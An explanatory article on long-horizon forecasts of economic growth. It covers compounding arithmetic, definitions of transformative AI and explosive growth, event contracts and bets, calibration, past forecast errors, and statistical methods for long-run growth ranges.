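# Long-horizon prediction markets on economic growth and transformative AI

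## How growth compounds and how forecasts of it are expressed

Long-horizon forecasts of economic growth estimate how much more a country or the world will produce ten, fifty or a hundred years from now. Economists publish some as single numbers. Others take the form of survey answers, questions on forecasting websites, contracts that traders buy and sell, bets between individuals, and the prices of bonds and shares. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these forecasts more pressing because economists' estimates of its effect on growth differ by orders of magnitude. In April 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to annual world growth in the medium term. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gave roughly even odds to widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30% a year before 2100.

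### Output, output per person and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP corrected for price changes. It leaves out much that people value, such as unpaid work, but nearly every growth forecast uses it. The correction for prices matters even over one year. In the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), world output at market exchange rates rises nearly 7%, from $118.2 trillion in 2025 to $126.3 trillion in 2026, while real growth on the same basis is only 2.6%. Inflation and currency movements account for the difference.

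Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP, converted to a common currency. Statisticians convert either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. Purchasing power parity gives more weight to countries with low prices, and several of the largest of these, India above all, are growing quickly. The IMF therefore projects world growth in 2026 of 3.1% at purchasing power parity but 2.6% at market rates. If sustained until 2100, growth of 3.1% a year would multiply world output by 9.6, while 2.6% would multiply it by only 6.7. A question about GWP in 2100 is therefore incomplete without the conversion method.

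GDP per person is GDP divided by population, so total GDP growth is roughly growth in GDP per person plus population growth. Fernald (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used this sum to explain an old rule of thumb for the United States. Output per person grew by about 2% a year from 1870 to 2007; with population growing by about ¾% a year, the rule implied total growth of around 2¾%. Fernald expected total growth of only 1½ to 1¾% because of weaker demographics and productivity.

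Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. RAND, an American research institute, lists three sources of its growth: better-qualified workers, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity, which is whatever growth the other two don't explain. Gordon (2018) measured productivity for the whole American economy and noted that the figures people usually quote cover only businesses. Modest changes in productivity growth add up to large differences in GDP. According to Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020), American productivity grew by over 2.8% a year in the decade to 2005 and then at half that pace. They calculated that American GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if the faster pace had continued.

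### The arithmetic of compounding

An economy that grows at a constant yearly rate g for T years multiplies its output by (1 + g)^T. Running the formula backwards gives the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would carry the first value to the last over the whole period:

g = (final output ÷ initial output)^(1/T) − 1

From 2026 to 2100 is 74 years, which gives the following multiples.

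| Yearly growth | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 | 37 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | about 1,160 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | about 270 million |

The world economy grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), and the IMF expects 3.1% a year for 2028 to 2031. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson noted that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The economy's doubling time therefore fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23. Naively extending this pattern gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades. However, output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady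 2% or so a year for 150 years. Davidson put some weight on both records, more on the recent one for the near future and more on the long one for distant dates.

An average growth rate does not show how growth varied from year to year. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year from 2026 to 2100, except for one decade at 30% a year. Output in 2100 is then about 91 times its 2026 level, which is a compound annual growth rate of 6.3%. Steady growth of 6.3% a year would reach the same level without an explosive decade, and the average would be the same whenever that decade occurred.

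### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it slightly more broadly for Open Philanthropy, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. His concrete examples included AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, unaided and at similar cost, and surveillance or autonomous weapons powerful enough to drive such a transition themselves.

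Comparison with the Industrial Revolution is still a loose standard. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a comparable change would consist of. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that the comparison tends to remind people of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature, so they picture something much smaller than he and his colleagues intended.

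Explosive growth means gross world product (GWP) growing by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu tightened this definition by requiring real GWP to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash. Macao's economy, for example, grew by 75% in 2023 according to the IMF, but after the collapse of 2020 and another bad year in 2022, its output was still about a fifth below its 2019 level. Guyana, by contrast, set new records every year as its oil industry expanded, and its output in 2024 was 5.4 times that of 2019, a compound rate of 40% a year. A small country can grow this fast by selling a newly found resource abroad, but the world as a whole has no outside customers, which is one reason the definition uses GWP.

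Transformative AI and explosive growth could each occur without the other, at least by definition. The Industrial Revolution raised world growth from a fraction of a percent to a few percent over generations, far short of 30%. AI that did the same at the same pace would be transformative but not explosive. AI could also transform societies through surveillance while adding little to GDP. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American think tank AEI, quotes the economist Matt Clancy as saying that ten years of growth at 20% would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2%.

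Some authors define transformative AI by its effect on growth, but their thresholds differ widely. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical average. If that average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5%. Ajeya Cotra, whose draft report Davidson was examining, required AI to drive GWP growth of 20 to 30% a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Growth is not part of that definition, though the paper describes growth of 20 to 30% as a possible result.

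The definition of transformative AI determines what a growth forecast can rule out. A reliable forecast of 3% growth every year until 2100 would rule out transformative AI this century under Cotra's definition, but would leave the question open under Karnofsky's.

### Five ways of stating a belief about growth

A point forecast is a single number, with no indication of how far wrong it might be. In October 2026 the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reported. Forecasters who are right gain reputation, usually within a year or two, once statistical offices have published their estimates. Even those estimates can change. The IMF put 2025 growth at 3.4% in April and at 3.5% in October.

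A probability distribution assigns a chance to every range of outcomes, for example 10% to growth below 1%, 80% to growth between 1% and 4%, and 10% to anything higher. Researchers collect distributions in surveys, where respondents usually have nothing to gain from accuracy. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which collect and score probability forecasts without trading, offer points and a public record. Forecasters receive the points when the question settles, meaning that its outcome is officially decided. A forecaster aged 40 in 2026 would have to wait until age 114 to receive points for a question about 2100.

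An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on American growth above 3% next year costs $0.30. A buyer who believes the chance is 40% expects an average payout of $0.40, a profit of $0.10, while someone who believes it is 20% expects to profit by selling. This trading pushes the price towards a level that balances the traders' money and opinions, which is why people read $0.30 as a probability of about 30%. When settlement is distant, the price also depends on how much a guaranteed $1 at that date is worth to traders today. If a trader sells before settlement, the profit depends on what the next buyer believes.

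A contract that pays $1 if growth exceeds a threshold gives one point on a probability distribution, and contracts at several thresholds also give the probability of growth falling between them. If a contract on growth above 3% costs $0.55 and one on growth above 5% costs $0.08, the implied chance of growth between 3% and 5% is 47%. These prices don't show how the probability is distributed above 5%, because the second contract pays the same $1 whether growth is 6% or 60%.

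*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon on whether American productivity in private business outside farming will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The bet cannot be settled until the figures for 2029 are out. The winner gets credit but no money, because the stakes on Long Bets, the site that hosts the bet, go to a charity the winner has named. A bet at even odds shows only that one party thinks the outcome more likely than not and the other thinks the reverse. Someone who puts the probability at 51% would take the same side as someone who puts it at 99%. The result of this bet also will not show what caused the growth. American productivity growth has picked up from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*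 observes that the acceleration began while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, which is evidence against AI being the only initial cause.

The price of an ordinary asset, such as a share or a government bond, also reflects beliefs about growth, without anyone having to state them. An investor who foresees a boom before others do can buy early and profit as soon as they agree, perhaps within weeks. Trading volumes in these markets are vast, so investors who are right can make a lot of money. But these prices are hard to interpret as growth forecasts, because a share price also depends on the company's future profits, taxes, interest rates and investors' willingness to take risks. An economy can boom while competition wipes out the profits of the companies that made the boom possible.

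Any of these can also be conditional, which means forecasting one thing on the assumption that another happens. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, Davidson's 30% for explosive growth this century assumes that sufficiently advanced AI is developed. A forecaster who gave that assumption a 60% chance would put the overall chance of explosive growth at 0.6 × 30% = 18%, plus any chance that it happens without such AI. Cotra's estimate of about 80% for transformative AI by 2100 would be the wrong number to use in place of the 60%, because her definition of transformative AI already includes the growth.

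Forecasts are also harder to score when they depend on conditions. In April, the IMF forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026, assuming that disruption from the war in the Middle East would fade by the middle of the year. It expected 2.5% if energy prices rose more and stayed high for longer. The disruption had not faded by October, when the war was still going on and oil cost more than $100 a barrel, but the IMF's forecast was again 3.1%, thanks largely to AI investment.

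### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten events is perfectly calibrated on them if seven happen. A single question is almost no test of calibration. In Metaculus' *Long Bets series*, for example, 14 forecasters together gave Brynjolfsson a 66% chance of winning his bet with Gordon, and neither outcome would show that 66% was wrong.

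Even over twenty questions, luck can strongly affect a forecaster's record. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events and those probabilities are right, two events should happen on average, but there is a 12% chance that none will and a 13% chance that four or more will. Four is also the expected count if the true probability is 20%, so a result of four doesn't show whether the forecaster was unlucky or wrong by a factor of two. With 200 such questions, the expected count is 20, and luck alone will rarely push it outside the range from 12 to 28. A count of 40 would therefore be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

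Nobody can assemble 200 unrelated questions about growth over 74 years. Three questions on whether world output in 2100 will be more than five, ten or twenty times today's level all depend on the same figure. Asking about many countries separately helps less than it seems to, because wars, financial crises and new technologies spread across borders.

### Median and mean

The median of a distribution is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The two are equal in a symmetrical distribution. In a distribution with a long upper tail, meaning a small chance of very high values, the mean is higher than the median, sometimes much higher.

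Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world economy grows by 3% a year until 2100, and a 10% chance that it does so except for one decade at 30% a year. Output in 2100 is then either 8.9 or about 91 times today's. The median is 8.9, and it would be the same if the chance of the boom were zero or 49%. The mean is about 17. The question of what yearly growth to expect therefore has three correct answers: the median rate of 3.0%, the mean rate of 3.3%, and the 3.9% constant rate that would produce the mean level of output.

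Compounding gives future output a long upper tail even when the distribution of growth rates is symmetrical. Davidson cites a survey of experts whose mean estimate for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and whose answers fitted a symmetrical bell curve. Over 74 years, growth of 2.1% a year multiplies output per person by 4.7. Growth one standard deviation lower multiplies it by 2.1, and growth one standard deviation higher multiplies it by 10.3, so the increase from faster growth is about twice the decrease from slower growth. If the logarithm of final output follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2). Here σ is about 0.8, so the mean multiple is 6.4, compared with a median of 4.7.

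Point forecasters seldom make clear whether their figure is a mean, a median or a mode. Fernald made clear that his 1½ to 1¾% was a modal forecast, the single most likely outcome, which the possibility of an unlikely boom can leave unchanged. Event contracts with a threshold near the middle of the distribution help to locate the median. A broad holding of shares is closer to a bet on the mean, because its owner gains more from a large boom than from a small one.

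## Past growth forecasts for ten years and longer, checked against what happened

Economists have published growth forecasts decades ahead since at least 1930, and many of their target dates have passed. Some economists misjudged total world output. Others picked the wrong countries as future leaders or failed to foresee that the trend was about to change. These errors can occur separately, because overestimating Brazil's output and underestimating India's may cancel out in the world total.

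### Ten-year forecasts of world growth

The fullest record comes from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters several times a year and publishes the average of their answers. Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara (2019), in *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, examined its long-term forecasts from 1998 to 2018, which give expected average growth six to ten years ahead. The data cover 20 advanced and 18 developing economies that together produce about 90% of world GDP. World growth was lower than forecast a decade earlier in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. The decade-old forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 points for forecasts made three years ahead. Even in 2010, when the world was rebounding from recession, the decade-old forecasts were too high for about half of the advanced economies.

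The eleven yearly errors are closer to one or two independent tests than to eleven, because the same shock can affect many countries for several years. The 2008 financial crisis hit most economies at once and held back growth for years afterwards. Kose and colleagues acknowledge that the period had an unusual series of bad shocks, including the euro area debt crisis and a fall in commodity prices.

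Evidence from Japan suggests that the crisis is only part of the explanation. In 2006 and 2007, researchers asked Japanese economists what growth they expected over the next ten years, assuming no major outside shock. The economist Masayuki Morikawa later compared their forecasts with actual growth, excluding 2008 and 2009. The forecasts were still too high on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *How often do economic forecasters get it right?* (2020). Specialists in macroeconomics and growth also overestimated growth, according to Unassuming Economist's *The accuracy of long-term growth forecasts by economics researchers*.

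After the crisis, forecasters lowered their expectations. In 2010 they expected the world economy to grow by 3.3% in 2020, but by 2018 their long-term forecast had fallen to 2.5%. Kose and colleagues warned that even this might prove too high, but growth has so far been slightly higher. The World Bank put world growth at 2.7% in 2025 and forecast 2.6% for 2026, according to investingLive's *World Bank lifts global growth outlook but warns of weakest decade* (2026). A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points means little, because the forecasters and the World Bank may weight countries differently. The lowest forecasts in the series have therefore been close so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the World Bank expects this to be the weakest decade since the 1960s.

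Official forecasts for shorter periods have the same bias in a milder form. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, compared the IMF's forecasts for 188 countries with actual growth. Forecasts from 1990 to 2007 overestimated growth by an average of 0.06 percentage points for the current year, 0.2 for the next year and about 0.34 for three to five years ahead. The IMF's five-year forecasts improve only a little on extrapolation. Kenny and Gehan (2023), in *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, cite an evaluation in which the errors in these forecasts were 84% as large as those from extending the last few years' growth.

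Small yearly errors become large when they compound. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 3% a year until 2100, but the world grows by only 1.8%. Output in 2100 is then 3.7 times today's instead of 8.9 times, so the forecast is about 2.4 times actual output. The table shows how far a forecast of 3% a year overstates output if actual growth falls short by the same amount every year.

| Overestimate of yearly growth | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 74 years |
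|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 3% | 9% | 24% |
| 0.6 points | 6% | 19% | 54% |
| 1.2 points | 12% | 42% | 138% |

Nobody knows whether a bias measured over ten years would last for 74, and later errors in the other direction might cancel some of it. But errors as large as past ones could hide a modest effect of AI on growth. The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 points to annual growth, which is less than the 1.2 points by which Consensus forecasters missed. If the world grew half a point faster than expected over the next decade, AI could explain the difference, but so could ordinary forecasting error. Explosive growth would be much easier to recognise, because even one decade of it would raise output in 2100 about tenfold, which no error in the Consensus record could explain.

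### Fast growers and the return to the average

Forecasts for individual countries go wrong in a more predictable way. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared countries' growth per person in successive decades from 1950 to 2010. The correlation between one decade and the next was only 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade explained 6% to 13% of the differences between countries in the next. With a gap of two decades, the correlation was 0.15 in one comparison and roughly zero in the other.

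Countries that have grown unusually fast therefore tend to fall back towards the average. A very good decade usually owes something to lasting strengths and something to luck, such as high prices for a country's exports, and the luck is unlikely to repeat itself. Ho and Mauro estimated how strong this tendency is over ten years:

next decade's yearly growth = 1.26 + 0.31 × last decade's yearly growth

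Growth rates here are per person. A country that grew by 6% a year would be expected to grow by about 3.1% a year over the next decade, and a country with no growth by nearly 1.3% a year.

Ho and Mauro then applied this formula to long-range forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff had prepared for 70 developing countries when checking whether governments could repay their debts. For a country that had grown by 2.4% a year, the average in the sample, the staff typically forecast 3.1% for the next decade, while the formula gave 2.0%. The gap was wider for forecasts twenty years ahead. Forecasts from Consensus Economics and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showed a similar bias.

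This gap of 1.1 points is close to the 1.2 points in the Consensus study, but the two gaps measure different things. Kose and colleagues compared forecasts with actual growth, while Ho and Mauro compared forecasts with a formula's predictions, because the staff's twenty-year forecasts went back only to 2006 and it was too early to check them. When Ho and Mauro tested the formula five years ahead, its median error was an underestimate of 0.08 points, compared with an overestimate of 0.34 points for the IMF. That is a good reason to prefer the formula to the IMF's forecasts on average, but it can miss large changes in growth. Low-income countries grew by 1.2% a year per person in the 1990s, from which the formula would have predicted about 1.6% for the 2000s. They grew by 3.1%.

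The staff expected fast growers to stay fast, but they also expected slow growers to rise above the average, so they were not simply extending recent growth. Ho and Mauro suggest some reasons in *Prognosis* (2015), a shorter article on the same research. Forecasters find it hard to justify predicting a slowdown when a country's schools and institutions haven't changed. They also hesitate to assume that a country recovering from a civil war will have another one, and they may assume that a government will carry out the reforms it has promised. Official forecasters may have their own reasons for optimism. The IMF's forecasts were around half a point more optimistic for countries about to enter one of its lending programmes.

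Some of the best-known mistakes in economic forecasting were predictions that another country would overtake the American economy. Pritchett and Summers recall that Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of doing so by the 1980s. Fogel (2005), in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II*, describes guessing when this would happen as a game that economists played in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, they made similar guesses about Japan.

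Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China kept growing at its recent 9.7% a year per person, its GDP would rise from $8.9 trillion in 2013 to $60 trillion in 2033. Their regressions, which allowed for the tendency of fast growth to fall back toward the average, predicted about $20 trillion. One regression predicted growth of 5.0% a year for the first decade. According to China's official figures, growth per person was between 5% and 6% a year from 2013 to 2023, slightly above that prediction and far below the 9.7% extrapolation.

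The return to the average describes countries' growth relative to one another. It is a reason to expect China's growth to slow, but the world has no larger group whose average it could return to. World growth could return to its own past rate, but that rate has risen greatly over the centuries. Someone who expects AI to raise growth everywhere is predicting that the average will rise, and a weak correlation between countries' growth in one decade and the next is not evidence against that.

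### Forecasts for a generation or a century ahead

The most successful very long forecast dates from the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, a published lecture, John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which implies compound growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He was replying to people who thought the rapid progress of the nineteenth century was over.

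The hundred years end in 2030, and Keynes looks likely to be right, though his range was wide, with the top twice the bottom. Summarising a 2024 paper by Jörg Bibow, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that industrialised countries have increased their GDP by four to eight times since 1930. This makes sense only per person, since Fogel's data show total American GDP growing fivefold between 1950 and 1999 alone. Keynes did much worse on the consequences of growth, expecting people to work only 15 hours a week by 2030. Crafts (2022) says in *The 15-Hour Week* that this will not happen. British people have taken much of their extra leisure in longer retirements instead.

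In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, looked 33 years ahead in their book *The Year 2000* and in an essay for Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000*. The book listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications did.

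The British economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, attributes the overall failure to extrapolation. Someone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicine and ways of living would have expected far more change than occurred. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener thus forecast best in the field that changed most, but a good forecast of computing would not have been enough to forecast growth, because the rest of the economy was changing more slowly than they thought.

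Kahn and Wiener also sorted countries into economic groups. According to Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?*, they put Britain in the same group as the Soviet Union, behind the United States, West Germany and Scandinavia, and put North Korea with South Korea. Britain's low ranking was defensible, since its GDP grew only 3.2-fold from 1950 to 1999, the least of the 15 economies in Fogel's table. But South Korea's GDP grew 39-fold, while North Korea remained poor.

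In 1992 the oil company Shell published two scenarios for the next few decades to allow for uncertainty. In "New Frontiers", open trade helped poor countries to catch up quickly, while in "Barricades" globalisation went into reverse. Kenny and Gehan compared both with the figures for 2020. The rich countries' share of world output fell by a little less than in New Frontiers, and income per person in the rest of the world grew faster than in Barricades, so on these measures the scenarios covered what happened. But even in Barricades, the more pessimistic scenario, income per person in the OECD countries doubled between 1990 and 2020, growing by 2.3% a year. It actually rose by 45%, or 1.2% a year. The comparison is rough, because Kenny and Gehan read Shell's numbers off graphs and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic.

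Goldman Sachs reviewed its own long-term projections in *The Path to 2075* (Daly and Gedminas, 2022). It found that its first set, published in 2003 for Brazil, Russia, India and China (the "BRICs") and several rich economies, had mostly underestimated how fast emerging economies would catch up over the next ten years. Its 2011 set, which covered 70 economies, overestimated growth from 2010 to 2019 by 0.6 percentage points a year, with countries weighted at purchasing power parity. This is half the error in the Consensus study, over a period that begins after the crash, which suggests that the crash explains a good part of the larger error.

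The errors for individual countries varied widely. The United States and China grew about as fast as Goldman had projected in 2011, and India grew slightly faster. Russia and Brazil, two of the four original BRIC countries, were among the biggest disappointments. Daly and Gedminas found little pattern in the errors. On average, countries did worse if their export prices fell relative to their import prices, but commodity prices are hard to predict, so this finding did little to improve the next forecast. In their new projections, Indonesia replaces Brazil and Russia among the largest emerging economies of 2050.

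Climate researchers need growth assumptions for the whole century, because emissions depend on how much the world produces. The UN's climate panel uses a set called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Kenny and Gehan describe how researchers built them. Experts first wrote several stories about the future, such as one in which the world moves gradually towards sustainability. They estimated births, deaths, migration and education under each story, and made assumptions about investment and how quickly poorer countries would catch up in productivity. Researchers then used models to turn these estimates and assumptions into GDP projections for each region up to 2100. The projections left out economic damage from climate change.

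These growth paths are hard to score because each is conditional on a story, and the researchers did not say how likely each story was. Slow growth would count against one path and in favour of another. The main papers on them also came out only in 2017, so about nine-tenths of the time from then to 2100 is still ahead.

The population figures behind such projections are more reliable than the other figures. In 1958 the United Nations forecast a population of 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual number was 6.1 billion. Most of the uncertainty about GDP is therefore about output per person, although population forecasts can change too. Daly and Gedminas note that the UN had expected the world's population to pass 11 billion, but now expects a peak of around 10 billion.

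### Missed changes of trend

Growth forecasts have sometimes been far too pessimistic, as they were after the Second World War. Fogel traces the American debate to Alvin Hansen, who argued in 1938 that the economy faced long-term stagnation because the frontier had closed, population growth was slowing and new technology no longer needed so much capital. Hansen's followers were mainly worried about unemployment and did not all expect GDP to stop growing, so their forecasts cannot be scored as precisely as those of Consensus Economics. Still, few economists foresaw the post-war boom, when output per person in Western Europe grew by about 3.8% a year, twice the long-term rate of the leading economies. Economists also failed to predict the rise of East Asia, and many dismissed it as a fluke once it had begun.

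Fogel recalls that Simon Kuznets, who won a Nobel prize for his work on growth, used to tell his students about even older mistakes. Economists in 1850 thought the progress of the previous decade was too great to continue, and economists at the end of the century thought the same about the previous fifty years. Kuznets thought science fiction writers had done better, although they had also been too pessimistic.

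After the boom years before 2008, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much growth. Growth in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, averaged 2.4% a year in the decade before 2007 and 1.2% in the fifteen years after it, according to Capital Economics' *Global economy's past performance is no guarantee of future long-term results*. By the end of that period, the G7's output was about 16% below its old trend. The consultancy's chief economist blames the common habit of assuming that recent trends will continue. Goldman's projections fit this explanation, since the 2003 set was too low after decades in which poor countries had seldom caught up with rich ones, and the 2011 set was too high after an exceptionally good decade for emerging economies.

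A much larger dataset supports the same idea. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied Consensus forecasts for 89 countries, with the longest series starting in 1989. They adjusted the data so that each country's average error was zero, which removed any general optimism, and then tested whether the remaining errors depended on how high the forecast was and how much forecasters had just revised it. Forecasts that were unusually high for a country were usually too high, and unusually low ones were usually too low. Forecasters also revised their long-term views too far in response to news. Both tendencies grew with the horizon and were more than twice as strong for forecasts six to ten years ahead as for those five years ahead. The basic pattern remained when Halperin and Mazlish dropped every forecast that covered the 2008 crisis.

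Moving unusual long-range forecasts part of the way back towards the country's normal growth rate would therefore fit the evidence better than subtracting 1.2 points from every forecast. A flat subtraction would have made the post-war forecasts worse, and it would lower pessimistic forecasts as much as optimistic ones. If forecasters raised their long-term estimates sharply after a few good years of AI investment, this record would be a reason to discount some of the increase.

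This reason would be weaker if AI changed the trend. Kose and colleagues observe that technologies on the scale of electricity or the car are rare and affect growth only gradually, so forecasters have little experience to learn from. The surveys in Halperin and Mazlish's data began long after electricity and cars had spread. Their results show how forecasters respond to ordinary booms and slumps, which may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a technology that raises growth permanently.

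### How few independent tests there are

The 96 years from 1930 to 2026 contain only one full period as long as the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Many forecasters could have made predictions for that period, but they would all have faced the same war, post-war boom and slowdown. There have been nine full decades since 1930, although reliable collections of ten-year forecasts cover only about the last three. Researchers can partly make up for this shortage by testing statistical models on old data. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the forecast ranges from some simple models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years.

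The choice of which old forecasts to examine also distorts the record. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, picked Kahn and Wiener's book partly because it was among the most famous works of professional futurism. A forecast may become famous because it was well written or because it was strikingly wrong. People still quote Samuelson on the Soviet Union as a warning, and they quote Keynes because his growth forecast held up. The pessimists Keynes was answering are mostly forgotten, as are any optimists who expected living standards to rise twentyfold.

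Pritchett and Summers give an example of how easily hindsight can produce a successful forecast. They projected Denmark's output per person 94 years forward from around the First World War, at its earlier growth rate of 1.9% a year, and came within about 1.3% of the true figure for 2010. The projection worked because Denmark had been growing at close to the average rate for successful countries and continued to, which nobody could have known beforehand. The same method would have seemed just as reasonable for Argentina, which was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, but it would have failed badly.

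Forecasters' reviews of their own work have a related weakness, because the reviewer chooses the period. Daly and Gedminas stopped their check of the 2011 projections at 2019 to leave out the pandemic, reasoning that most of the lost output would return. That is defensible, but a long-range forecast also has to allow for large shocks. The Consensus data avoid most of these problems, because the firm recorded the forecasts in advance and researchers can score all of them together. But even the longest series start in 1989, too late to include the large underestimates of the post-war years.

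## Statistical and expert ranges for growth over 50 to 100 years

Surveys of forecasters go back only a few decades, but estimates of national output go back to the 1870s and in some cases further. Economists have used these estimates to calculate ranges for average growth over the next 50 or 100 years, each with a stated probability. If a 68% range runs from 1% to 3% a year, there should be a 68% chance that average growth falls within it. For a bell curve, the 68% range covers values within one standard deviation of the mean.

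### Building a range from past growth

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed a method that several later studies have used. It filters out short swings in a country's yearly growth rates by fitting a small number of slow waves to them. Lunsford and West applied it to 48 years of data using eight waves, with cycles ranging from 12 to 96 years, so most booms and recessions dropped out. This left nine numbers, one for the average growth rate and one for the size of each wave.

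Müller and Watson discard the short swings because they are often a poor guide to the long ones. The filtering also simplifies the mathematics, because each remaining number is a weighted average over many years, and such averages roughly follow a bell curve even if growth in single years does not.

The next step is to model how persistent the slow movements are. In the simplest model, growth in each year is an independent draw around a fixed average. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then

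σ × √(1/h + 1/T)

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, h is the number of years ahead and T is the number of years of data. The first term reflects luck in the future, and the second reflects uncertainty about the true average. With 150 years of data, a 74-year horizon and a σ of 3 percentage points, the result is about 0.4 points. Good and bad years mostly cancel out, so the range narrows as the horizon lengthens.

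At the other extreme, the growth rate wanders. Each year's rate equals the previous year's plus a random change with standard deviation s, and there is no fixed average to return to. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then

s × √((h + 1)(2h + 1) / 6h)

which for 74 years is about 5 times s. Even if the growth rate typically changed by only 0.2 points a year, the 68% range would extend a full point either side of the forecast, and it would widen as the horizon lengthened.

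Growth could also lie between these extremes, and about a century of data contains too few long swings to show where. Müller and Watson therefore treat persistence as another unknown. They calculate forecasts for several degrees of persistence and average them, giving more weight to the degrees that fit the data better. They widen the range further so that its stated probability holds whatever the true persistence is.

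Forecasts of American growth per person from 2021 to 2045 depend heavily on how long changes in growth are assumed to last. Using data from 1973 to 2020, Lunsford and West calculated a 68% range of 1.2% to 2.3% a year if growth soon returns to a fixed average. The range was 0.7% to 2.3% when they treated the persistence of changes as unknown, and −2.3% to 2.2% when they assumed that growth drifts without returning to a fixed average.

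*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) extended the method to 113 countries, which produced 96% of world GDP in 2017. Its data on output per person run from 1900 to 2017, though for many countries they start only in 1950. In the model, a country's output per person depends on a global trend and the country's gap from that trend. The growth rate of the global trend can drift over time, and the gaps of similar countries can move together.

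Income gaps between countries close very slowly. In 90% of the estimates, half of a gap takes between 78 and 502 years to disappear, so a poor country could easily stay relatively poor for the whole century. Müller and colleagues got narrower ranges by studying the countries together than by studying each one alone, but they still describe the uncertainty over 100 years as very wide.

### How often outcomes fell inside the ranges

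Lunsford and West tested these methods by pretending to forecast from various dates in the past. The 2021 version of their study covers 23 mostly rich countries and five variables: growth in GDP per person, productivity growth, inflation, and short- and long-term interest rates. The GDP data cover 17 of them from 1871 to 2017. The first test used data up to 1918 to calculate 68% ranges for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then repeated the test from each later year until the data ran out.

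For growth in GDP per person, the median share of outcomes inside the ranges, across countries and methods, was 72% at 10 years, 74% at 25 years and 57% at 50 years. The ideal share was 68%, but individual shares varied widely around the median. Lunsford and West found that the share was within ten points of the ideal for 58% of the combinations of country and method at 10 years, 31% at 25 years and 19% at 50 years.

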